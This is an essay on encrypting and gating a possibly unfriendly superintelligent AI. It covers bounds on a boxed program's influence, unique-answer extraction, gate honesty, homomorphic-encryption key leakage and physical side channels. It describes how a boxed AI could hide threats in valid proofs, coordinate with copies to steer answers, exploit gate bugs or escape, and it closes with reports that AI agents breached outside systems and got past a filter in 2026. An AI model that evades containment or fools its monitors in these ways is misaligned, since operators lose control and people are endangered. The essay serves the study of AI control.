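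Most useful problems have many valid answers. A proof stays valid when two steps that don't depend on each other are swapped, so a proof with 100 pairs of such steps can hide a 100-bit message. Christiano warned that a correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, could contain an encoded threat. A program that correctly predicts the motion of galaxies could also be a destructive AI.

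Free text is the most useful output and the hardest to limit. In 2010, a commenter proposed having the AI write a textbook on how to build a friendly AI. Several generations of researchers would then each rewrite it for the next, to remove any manipulation. Christiano said he would be very afraid of this, because a textbook that could take over a reader's mind could also make that reader write another one like it. Someone else doubted that printed words could do this to anyone. Even if they can't, one error hidden too well for readers to notice could make the AI they build from the textbook unfriendly.

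### A bound on the program's influence

A short calculation limits the harm that a message of *k* bits can do. Let d(m) be the probability of a disaster if the operators receive the message *m*. If they received a message chosen at random from the 2ᵏ possibilities, the probability of a disaster would be the average,

p = 2⁻ᵏ Σ d(m).

The program will choose the worst message it can find, *m*\*. But no single term of a sum of non-negative numbers can exceed the whole sum, so

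d(m\*) ≤ Σ d(m) = 2ᵏ · p.

This bound needs no hardness assumption and holds however capable the program is. It also holds if the danger depends on circumstances the program has information about, such as the readers' weaknesses, because the same inequality applies in each set of circumstances.

With *k* = 10 there are 1,024 messages. If p = 10⁻⁹, the program can cause a disaster with probability at most 1,024 × 10⁻⁹, or about one in a million. In the worst case, only one of the messages is dangerous.

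Each extra bit doubles the bound. If *p* stayed at 10⁻⁹, 20 bits would allow a probability of about one in a thousand. At 30 bits, the bound would be 1.07, which is no limit because every probability is at most 1. Four characters of ordinary text take 32 bits, at eight bits per character. A page of 2,000 characters takes 16,000 bits, and keeping the bound at one in a million would require *p* to be below 10⁻⁴⁸⁰⁰.

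In reality, *p* would probably fall as messages got longer, because most long random strings are gibberish. But if even one *k*-bit message is certain to cause a disaster, *p* is at least 2⁻ᵏ and the bound is at least 1. The operators can therefore get reassurance from the bound only if they already know that no *k*-bit message is certain to cause a disaster, which is most of what they wanted to find out.

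It is also hard to see how anyone could measure *p*. To be 95 per cent confident that it is below 10⁻⁹, a tester would have to send about three billion random messages without a disaster. The readers would have to believe that each message came from a superintelligence, or they might ignore some that they would otherwise act on. *p* also depends on what the readers do with the answer. Ten bits that report a measurement are probably safer than ten bits that select one of 1,024 untested drugs for a factory to make.

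For very short messages, the operators can instead list every possible message and decide beforehand how to respond to each. Christiano trusted a single bit for this reason, since people who have considered everything the program can do are unlikely to be surprised. However, the operators need to count the bits from all runs together, because thirty one-bit runs give the program, or a series of similar programs, as many combinations as one 30-bit message.

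The gate can improve the bound by reducing the number of possible messages. If only N messages can come out, N replaces 2ᵏ, and *p* becomes the average danger of those N messages. For the factoring problem, N is 2, counting "fail". But the average danger may be high. Christiano mentioned the possibility that almost all cures for cancer would also wipe out humanity, in which case a cure would be dangerous even if the program had no influence over which one came out.

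*Information theoretic boxing of superintelligences* also uses information theory to study how much control a box provides, but it examines limits on what the program receives instead of what it sends.

### Making the answer unique

Christiano's follow-up post tried to extract a single answer from problems that have many. The operators would put a fresh AI in the box for each question and release only one bit of its output. They would first find the length of the shortest valid answer, then ask whether a valid answer of that length starts with 0, and continue until they had every bit. If the valid answers were 0110, 1011 and 1101, they would get 0110 because it comes first in numerical order, not because an AI chose it.

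The post also describes a faster method, which uses random constraints to cut the number of valid answers to one. The last AI then sends that answer. Christiano estimated that about 80 questions would be enough to extract a proof a trillion bits long.

Neither method can catch a false no. An AI that claims to have an answer must submit it for checking, so the gate can catch a false yes, but an AI that claims to have none submits nothing to check. If every AI withheld 0110, the operators would conclude that no valid answer starts with 0 and would eventually arrive at 1011, so the AIs would together have chosen the answer even though each sent only one bit.

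Christiano hoped to prevent this by rewarding each AI that gave an answer and punishing each one that didn't. An AI that cared most about avoiding punishment would then always answer if it could. Yudkowsky objected that the AIs could coordinate without contact by predicting one another's decisions. Another commenter replied that an AI with the assumed preferences would gain nothing by coordinating, but thought that real AIs were very unlikely to have those preferences. Christiano later added a note that the scheme "doesn't work at all". The operators can therefore rely on an answer being unique only if the problem has just one possible answer.

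### Keeping the gate honest

The program is allowed to send only one bit to people, but it can send millions to the gate, and a programming error in the gate might let the program take control of it. Christiano advised accepting only a string of a fixed length and never building a gate too complex for its makers to verify.

Another commenter suggested requiring an answer to pass several gates. If each of two gates had a 50 per cent chance of having a flaw the AI could exploit, and the flaws were independent, the AI would have only a 25 per cent chance of being able to fool both. Somebody else pointed out that nobody could be confident the flaws were independent. Collusion in MPC raises the same difficulty, because identical software can expose every machine at once.

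The program that decides whether an answer may leave the box can be a few lines of code if the answer is a list of a number's factors, but to screen free text it would have to recognise harm in general. Researchers showed in 2026 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are significant computational barriers to making AI safe by filtering.

### Certifying a friendly AI

Christiano's original gate had the even harder task of checking a proof that the AI that Hal designed was friendly. Yudkowsky objected that an AI from a hostile designer needs far stronger proof methods than one that its makers built up themselves. Christiano thought certifying a friendly AI would still be easier than finding one.

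One commenter explained how this could be true. Suppose theorists had a system of equations and could prove that every solution encoded a friendly AI. They might be unable to solve the equations themselves, but if Hal gave them a solution, they could substitute it in and check whether it worked. The commenter added that writing down the equations would be the difficult part.

Yudkowsky and Christiano make different assumptions about this specification. Yudkowsky takes the makers' good intentions for granted. His proofs need to show only that each new version has the same goals as the last, and they don't have to define friendliness for an arbitrary program. Christiano's gate needs a complete formal definition of friendliness that is correct even for programs written by an enemy. Checking a proof against that definition would be easy, but it wouldn't show that the definition matches what people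 mean by "friendly".

An error in the definition also matters more when the author is hostile. Suppose the definition wrongly accepts one dangerous program for every billion safe ones. People who weren't looking for that program would probably never find it, but a superintelligence could search for it and submit it with a valid proof. The factor of 2ᵏ from the bound applies here too, with whole programs as the messages. One participant in the 2010 discussion said that any false positives would be bad for this reason, while another noted that wrongly rejecting a good AI would do no harm.

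Christiano is right that checking an answer is easier than finding one, but this doesn't answer Yudkowsky's objection, because nobody in the discussion had a definition to check against. Christiano's argument works better for smaller problems. One commenter suggested giving the AI only the parts of the task that have a secure proof procedure, though another expected such parts to be rare.

### How a published answer can expose the key

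Releasing even a harmless answer can weaken the encryption around the program that produced it. The usual security definition for fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) covers an attacker who has ciphertexts but never sees a decrypted result. In some schemes, publishing a result can reveal the secret key.

CKKS, the approximate scheme behind the Llama measurements, shows the problem most clearly. It encrypts numbers, and decryption returns each number plus a small error. With the earlier toy key, 17, and arithmetic modulo 101, the operators encrypt the number 20 using *a* = 40 and an error of 2 by computing b = 40 × 17 + 20 + 2 = 96. The key holder computes 96 − 40 × 17 and gets 22. If she publishes 22, anyone with the ciphertext can subtract it from 96 to get 74, then solve 40s = 74 (mod 101) to find the key, s = 17. The error was supposed to hide the key, but the published answer contains the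 error, so subtracting the answer removes it.

*HE-OFT* (2026) attributes this kind of attack to the cryptographers Li and Micciancio and notes that the attacker doesn't need to know the correct answer. Someone who stole the ciphertexts before the answer came out could recover the key and decrypt the boxed program.

Li and Micciancio proposed a stricter definition of security, IND-CPA-D, which *Verified Pythagorean Composition for Adaptive Cryptographic Games* (2026) presents as a game. The attacker submits pairs of messages, and a referee encrypts either the first message of every pair or the second. The attacker can ask the referee to compute on the ciphertexts. The referee records what each ciphertext would contain in either case, and decrypts a ciphertext for the attacker only if the two values agree. The attacker wins by working out which messages the referee encrypted.

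A box with an output needs this definition. Suppose the dangerous program *p* and the harmless program *p₀* both fail the test. The attacker sees "fail" either way, and a scheme that meets the definition keeps the two programs indistinguishable even after the result is released. The inequality h(p) ≤ h(p₀) + ε therefore still holds, but only for programs that produce the same output.

Exact schemes round the noise away before they return an answer. Cryptographers believed until recently that this made the schemes safe, according to *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (2026), but two teams then recovered keys from several widely used software libraries. Rounding hides the noise only while the answer is correct, so an attacker who sees a wrong answer learns that the noise has passed its limit.

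The original toy scheme, which stores a bit as odd or even noise, shows how much this can reveal. The ciphertext (40, 79) encrypts 1 and has noise 5. An intruder who controls the evaluator can add an even number to 79, which increases the noise without changing the bit. If she adds 44, the noise is 49 and the key holder still gets 1. If she adds 46, the noise is 51, which wraps around to −50, and the key holder gets 0. Only an original noise of 5 fits both results. The intruder subtracts it from 79, gets 74 and solves the same equation as before.

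*Side Channel Analysis in Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) describes an attack of this kind on two FHE libraries. The attack also used the timing of the computation. It took 19,838 queries to the key holder to recover a 630-bit TFHE key, and 7,565 to recover a 500-bit FHEW key.

A box that releases one verdict and then stops can at most double the intruder's chance of finding the key, because she could guess the verdict without seeing it and be right half the time. After *k* verdicts, her chance can grow by a factor of at most 2ᵏ, a bound that offers no protection after thousands of runs.

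Long answers are riskier because the intruder could replace the encrypted answer with something else. *Verifiable Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2023) explains that decrypting a malformed ciphertext can return part of the secret key. The intruder may not have to make a malformed ciphertext, because the evaluation keys contain encrypted information about the secret key and can look like ordinary ciphertexts. If the key holder decrypted an evaluation key and published the result, she would reveal her own secret key. *Danger of using fully homomorphic encryption* (2019) reports recovering a key from Microsoft's SEAL library with a single decryption, and advises against homomorphic encryption wherever the evaluator might learn decrypted results.

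The operators can reduce these risks. In an exact scheme, they can choose parameters that make a wrong answer extremely unlikely. This is easier for a box than for a general service, because they know the whole circuit beforehand. They still need a way to check that the evaluator followed that circuit.

In an approximate scheme, the key holder can add a large random error before publishing the answer. *A Critical Look into Threshold Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (2026) follows a guideline that sets the error's variance at 2^λ times that of the ciphertext's own noise. For λ = 128, the typical error is 2⁶⁴ times larger than that noise, so the scheme needs about 64 extra bits of room to keep the answer readable. Real systems may add much less. The *HE-OFT* software adds only eight times the noise of a fresh ciphertext, and according to its documentation of the attack,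 averaging over repeated queries can remove the protection. Averaging 64 independent errors would reduce the typical error by a factor of eight.

An MPC box avoids the problem. If the machines randomise their shares of the answer before handing them over, the shares reveal only the answer, even to someone with unlimited computing power.

### Releasing only approved answers

An MPC box also makes it easier to keep a rejected answer secret. The machines can compute a result that equals the answer if it passes the test and is all zeros if it doesn't, then send the operators only their shares of that result. No one has a key to the rejected answer, although enough machines could still recover it together.

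In an FHE box, the key holder can decrypt everything, so the operators have to trust her not to look. *Functional encryption* could remove the temptation to look. Aragon's *Indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) for general circuits* describes how the owner of a master key can issue a restricted key for a function *f*, which turns an encryption of *m* into f(m). If *f* gives the same result for two messages, no computationally bounded attacker can tell their encryptions apart.

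For a box, *m* would be the program, and *f* would run it for a fixed number of steps, apply the test and return either the approved answer or "fail". The operators would issue one restricted key and destroy the master key. The evaluator could then read an approved answer directly, without a key holder.

Christiano's idea of obfuscating a program that contains the key and applies the test could do the same job. Boaz Barak and his colleagues suggested indistinguishability obfuscation in the same 2001 paper that proved a stronger kind impossible, as Barak recounts in his survey *Hopes, fears, and software obfuscation*. But indistinguishability obfuscation only makes programs with identical behaviour look alike, so it doesn't automatically hide a key.

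Cryptographers avoid this problem by having the evaluator run the boxed program twice, under two different FHE keys, and produce a proof that it followed the circuit both times. The obfuscated program checks this proof and decrypts the result of the first run. A version that contained the second key and decrypted the second run would behave identically, so nobody could tell the two versions apart. When the obfuscated program contains only the second key, ordinary FHE security allows the security proof to replace the first copy of the boxed program with a harmless one that gives the same output. The security proof then switches to the first key and replaces the second copy in the same way. An intruder can also no longer forge the verdict, because the obfuscated program rejects any result that lacks a valid proof from the evaluator.

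Christiano later called this a more natural tool for his box than homomorphic encryption, though an even slower one. He stopped endorsing the proposal without saying why, but he still thought the cryptography was fine, so his change of mind isn't evidence of a flaw in the cryptography.

Obfuscation was discouragingly slow in 2020, when *Indistinguishability Obfuscation* described simple calculations that would take several days. Its security is also less settled than that of FHE. In *Candidate Obfuscation via Oblivious LWE Sampling*, Wee and Wichs (2021) presented a design that might resist quantum computers, but they couldn't prove it secure under a standard assumption and had to introduce a new one. The security of a box that used their design to guard its output would depend on both that assumption and LWE.

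## Checking the physical machine against the proof

The proofs behind an encrypted box are about numbers that only certain parties have. But a real box is made of computers, which also draw power, give off radio waves, keep old copies of files and sometimes repeat their random numbers. The guarantee holds only if these computers behave as the proof assumes, and they can fail to at every stage.

| Stage | What the proof assumes | How a computer can depart from it |
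|---|---|---|
| Key generation | All keys are equally likely | The generator favours some keys |
| Randomness | Every encryption or sharing uses fresh random numbers | The operators restart the computer from a saved copy, and it repeats its old numbers |
| Encryption or splitting | Outsiders see only the result | The computer radiates the program's text while encrypting it |
| Evaluation | The evaluator has only ciphertexts, or one set of shares | Its memory still contains an unencrypted copy from training |
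| Storage | The key, or the other machines' shares, stay secret | Backup software copies two machines' shares to one disk |
| Decryption | The key holder reveals only the approved output | Her computer leaks the key while using it |

### A pad machine that gave away its messages

During the Second World War, the US Army and Navy encrypted teletypewriter messages with a Bell Telephone device, the 131-B2, that combined each message with a one-time pad on tape. According to *TEMPEST*, a declassified account by the US National Security Agency, a Bell researcher noticed by accident in 1943 that an oscilloscope in a distant part of the laboratory showed a spike whenever the machine advanced a step. When he examined the spikes, he found he could read the message.

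The Army's Signal Corps doubted that anyone could exploit this in practice, so Bell placed engineers in a building on Varick Street in New York, across the street from a Signal Corps cipher centre and about 80 feet away. They recorded signals for about an hour. Three or four hours later, they had recovered about 75 per cent of the text the centre was encrypting.

The 800-metre range sometimes given in this story has no good source. The NSA mentions half a mile only as a distance that emissions from electrical equipment in general can sometimes travel. In 1951 the CIA reported reading plain text from a 131-B2 a quarter of a mile away, but it did so by tapping the signal line.

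The one-time pad theorem assumes that the eavesdropper sees only the ciphertext. Suppose a relay in the mixer produces a spike when the message bit is 1 and no spike when it is 0. For the message 1011, the spikes follow the pattern 1011 whatever the key is. The ciphertext still reveals nothing about the message, but engineers across the street could read the message from the spikes.

### Pads that the Soviet Union printed twice

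Soviet trade offices, diplomats and spies abroad encrypted their messages to Moscow by turning the text into numbers with a codebook, then adding digits from a one-time pad. In February 1943, US Army codebreakers began to study these messages in a project later called Venona. Benson (1995), in a history of the project for NSA, lists three ways to break such a system: obtaining the pads, working out exactly how their makers generated the digits, or finding misused pads.

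The third way worked. The company that made the pads for the KGB, the Soviet spy agency, had produced about 35,000 duplicate pages, according to Cryptologic Almanac's *VENONA*, which attributes the duplication to pressure from the German advance on Moscow. Hatch (2022), in *Venona*, gives this as only the probable reason. The Soviets sent the duplicates to users far apart, so a page used to encrypt a spy's report might also be used to encrypt a trade office's list of supplies. But their messages included some of the pad's digits unencrypted. When the same digits appeared in the right place in two messages, the analysts knew that both had used the same page.

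Suppose the two messages contain the code groups 4071 and 6520, and the pad digits for both are 8356. Adding digit by digit without carrying gives 2327 and 4876. Subtracting the second result from the first without borrowing removes the pad and leaves 8551, the difference between the two code groups. An analyst who guesses that the first group is 4071 can then work out that the second must be 6520. If both groups are common in other messages, the guess is probably right. If each message had used a different pad page, the second group could be anything.

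Even then, the analysts also had to reconstruct the codebook, and they read only about 3,000 of the many thousands of messages, often only in part. NSA's *Venona Story* explains that the translations mark some passages as "unrecoverable" because the Soviet mistake didn't affect them. The project ended in October 1980 without recovering those passages. The Soviets lost the theorem's protection only where they had broken its rule against reusing pages.

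### Randomness in a modern box

Both kinds of encrypted box are vulnerable to the Soviet mistake. Suppose the computer that encrypts the boxed program gets stuck and uses the same random numbers, *a* = 40 and *e* = 2, to encrypt a 1 and then a 0. With the toy LWE key, 17, the ciphertexts are (40, 79) and (40, 78). Anyone who sees that they share a mask can subtract 78 from 79 and conclude that the bits were 1 and 0.

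Suppose the operators of an MPC box share the secrets 3 and 5 using the same random slope, with the lines 3 + 2x and 5 + 2x. Machine 1 receives 5 and 7, and can subtract them to find that the secrets differ by 2. The proof no longer applies, even though no machines have colluded.

Some mistakes are harder to notice. If the encryption software left out the small errors that are added to protect the key, it would still pass every test that encrypts a bit and decrypts it again, but anyone who knew the value of a single encrypted bit could solve for the key.

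Testing the output can't establish that a generator is truly random either. A secure pseudorandom generator's output passes every efficient test, yet anyone who knows the seed can compute all the numbers. In *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, Christiano considered fresh quantum randomness much safer than such a generator. Benson mentions that American codebreakers broke a German diplomatic one-time pad system during World War II because the machine that produced its numbers was too predictable.

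Operators can correct a weak source of random bits if they know how weak it is. Suppose they have 10,000 independent bits, each of which is 1 with probability 0.51. These bits make a poor pad, but even the most likely string has a probability of only about 2⁻⁹⁷¹⁴. The *leftover hash lemma* shows that a randomly chosen hash function can compress the string into 9,458 bits that are within a statistical distance of 2⁻¹²⁸ of perfect randomness. This requires no computational hardness assumption, but the operators have to be right about the bias.

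### What the evaluator may leak

One commenter on Christiano's post mentioned timing attacks, along with Meltdown and Spectre, two processor flaws that let one program discover what another has in memory. The commenter asked how anyone could know that the box had no similar flaw. Christiano answered that those attacks work on computers that handle secrets in unencrypted form, whereas the evaluator has only ciphertexts. Even if it broadcast its entire memory, listeners would still have to break the encryption to learn anything about the program.

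This is correct for FHE, and it is an advantage over ordinary isolation, but it depends on keeping the evaluator separate from everything else. If the operators trained the AI on the same processors, an unencrypted copy might remain in memory, and the evaluator's emissions could depend on it. If they kept the key on the same machine, a flaw like Spectre could expose it. A recording of the evaluator's emissions may also be as useful as a stolen ciphertext, so an outsider could store it until someone breaks LWE.

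The computers that handle the key have no such protection. Anyone who has recorded the ciphertexts and then learns the key from these computers' emissions can decrypt them. The key can be far shorter than the program. Researchers have attacked 630-bit TFHE keys, and leaking a key of that length would expose the entire program, even if its weights took up 16 gigabytes.

Faint leaks also add up when a computer uses the same key repeatedly. If an eavesdropper can guess a key bit correctly 51 per cent of the time by watching one decryption, a majority vote over her guesses from 10,000 decryptions with independent noise will be right about 98 per cent of the time. A box that decrypts one verdict and then stops gives her only one decryption to watch.

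Encryption is a particular problem because the computer doing it has to handle the unencrypted program. If the computer's emissions reveal the program's text, as the 131-B2's emissions revealed the messages it encrypted, an outsider could copy the program. The containment argument doesn't cover this stage, because the emissions can depend on that text. The program isn't running yet and can't react to anything, but someone or something could have written its text to produce a particular signal. The operators therefore need to treat the encryption machine as part of the danger.

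### Combining leaks from several machines

In an MPC box, Christiano's reply applies to each machine separately and needs no hardness assumption. Machine 1 can leak all its shares and messages without revealing anything about the program. But an eavesdropper who receives signals from two machines can combine them, which has the same effect as collusion even if nobody at either site broke a rule.

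Even imprecise leaks can narrow down the secret. Suppose the secret is 3, and machines 1 and 2 hold the shares 5 and 7, modulo 11. An eavesdropper learns that the first share is 4, 5 or 6 and the second is 6, 7 or 8. Neither fact rules out any secret by itself. But the secret is twice the first share minus the second, so together the two facts narrow it to the numbers from 0 to 6.

MPC limits the damage from leaks better than FHE does, because it has no short key that would reveal the rest of the program. If each of two machines leaks 1,000 bits, an eavesdropper learns at most 1,000 bits about the program. She learns nothing from the first leak alone, and the second can't add more than its own length.

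Noise also helps the operators. Suppose a program bit is the XOR of one bit on each machine, and the eavesdropper can guess each of these bits correctly 51 per cent of the time. She gets the program bit right if both guesses are right or both are wrong, which has probability

0.51² + 0.49² = 0.5002.

She would now need about 25 million observations instead of 10,000 to reach the same 98 per cent. Chip designers use this effect inside single devices, such as bank cards, by splitting secrets into random shares. But the machines must refresh their shares before each observation, or the eavesdropper could average her readings from each machine separately and combine the results. The noise on the two machines must also be independent, which it might not be if they share a building or power supply.

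### Shielding, distance and destroyed keys

Bell suggested three remedies for the 131-B2: shielding to block radiation, filters to stop signals travelling along wires, and masking to hide the signals among others. It built a version with shielding and filters, but had to enclose the machine almost completely. The enclosed machine overheated and was hard to maintain, and the Signal Corps rejected it.

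The Signal Corps told commanders to control a zone about 100 feet across around each communications centre. The edge was only 50 feet from the middle, but Bell's engineers had read messages from 80 feet away. A later rule required 200 feet in every direction. The NSA calls this figure arbitrary, chosen largely because most stations couldn't secure a bigger area. Stations could also comply by running at least ten teletypewriters at once to mask the signals.

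Some remedies left a leak in place or made one worse. Engineers modified a teletypewriter so that all its relays operated together and produced one spike for each character instead of five, but the size of the spike still depended on the character. Ordinary soundproofing tiles made it easier to eavesdrop with a microphone in the room, because recordings were clearer with fewer echoes.

Distance weakens a signal without removing it. In open air, a radio signal is about 1,700 times weaker at a kilometre than at 80 feet, but an eavesdropper can partly compensate with a better antenna and more processing. *Eavesdropping attacks on computer displays* warns that amateurs can now obtain equipment that only well-funded spies once had. Researchers have also shown that computers with no network connection can leak data. Shielding and distance are still worthwhile for the machines that handle keys,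 but they don't satisfy the proof's assumption that nothing leaks.

If the box never releases an answer, the operators can destroy the key before the evaluator starts, so that no computer holds it while the AI runs. Christiano suggested that the most cautious operators also shred the key, since an AI would then have to recover it from the shredded remains. Hashing can make the destruction more reliable. The operators could derive a 630-bit key from a terabyte of random bits with a randomly chosen hash function, then destroy the terabyte. By the leftover hash lemma, if at least 886 bits of that randomness are permanently lost, whatever remains reveals almost nothing about the key. The operators must also erase every working copy of the key, which is harder to confirm.

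*Leakage-resilient cryptography* is designed to stay secure even when part of the secret key leaks. In 2009, Akavia, Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan showed that Regev's original LWE encryption remains secure even if a large part of its secret key leaks, as long as the total stays below a fixed limit. But a computer that leaks a little with every decryption will eventually exceed any fixed limit. Their result also doesn't cover the evaluation keys that FHE adds.

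### Checking the software

Some commenters in 2010 thought cryptography would make the box less reliable. One had more trust in a system that denies access by checking a single bit than in any cryptosystem. Another expected fewer people to review encryption software written specially for boxing an AI. Christiano agreed that most failures in practice come from the system around the cryptography, but thought this system would be extremely simple for a box.

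Encryption reduces the amount of software that has to be correct to keep the program secret. A bug in the evaluator can produce a wrong answer, which may be dangerous if someone decrypts it, but the bug can't expose the program because the evaluator only handles it in encrypted form. The operators can therefore concentrate on the much smaller body of code that generates keys, encrypts and decrypts. In an ordinary sandbox, the AI runs unencrypted, and a flaw in the operating system or processor might let it out.

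In 2010, Christiano thought that proving an encryption program correct was far beyond the available tools, but he expected people to do it long before they built a general AI. They have at least partly done so. Since 2017, Firefox has included encryption code that researchers verified with machine-checked proofs. Such a proof shows that the code computes what its specification requires, and some also show that secret data doesn't affect which instructions run or which memory addresses they use. A proof of this kind would catch encryption software that left out the errors, but not the fault in the 131-B2, which combined each message with its tape correctly.

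Verified code doesn't contain an AI if the operators connect its machine to the wrong network. The AI escapes reported in 2026 appear to have involved configuration and network access, not broken ciphers. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic's models breached outside organisations during misconfigured tests, and the Press Trust of India reported that an OpenAI agent got past a filter on internet address lookups.
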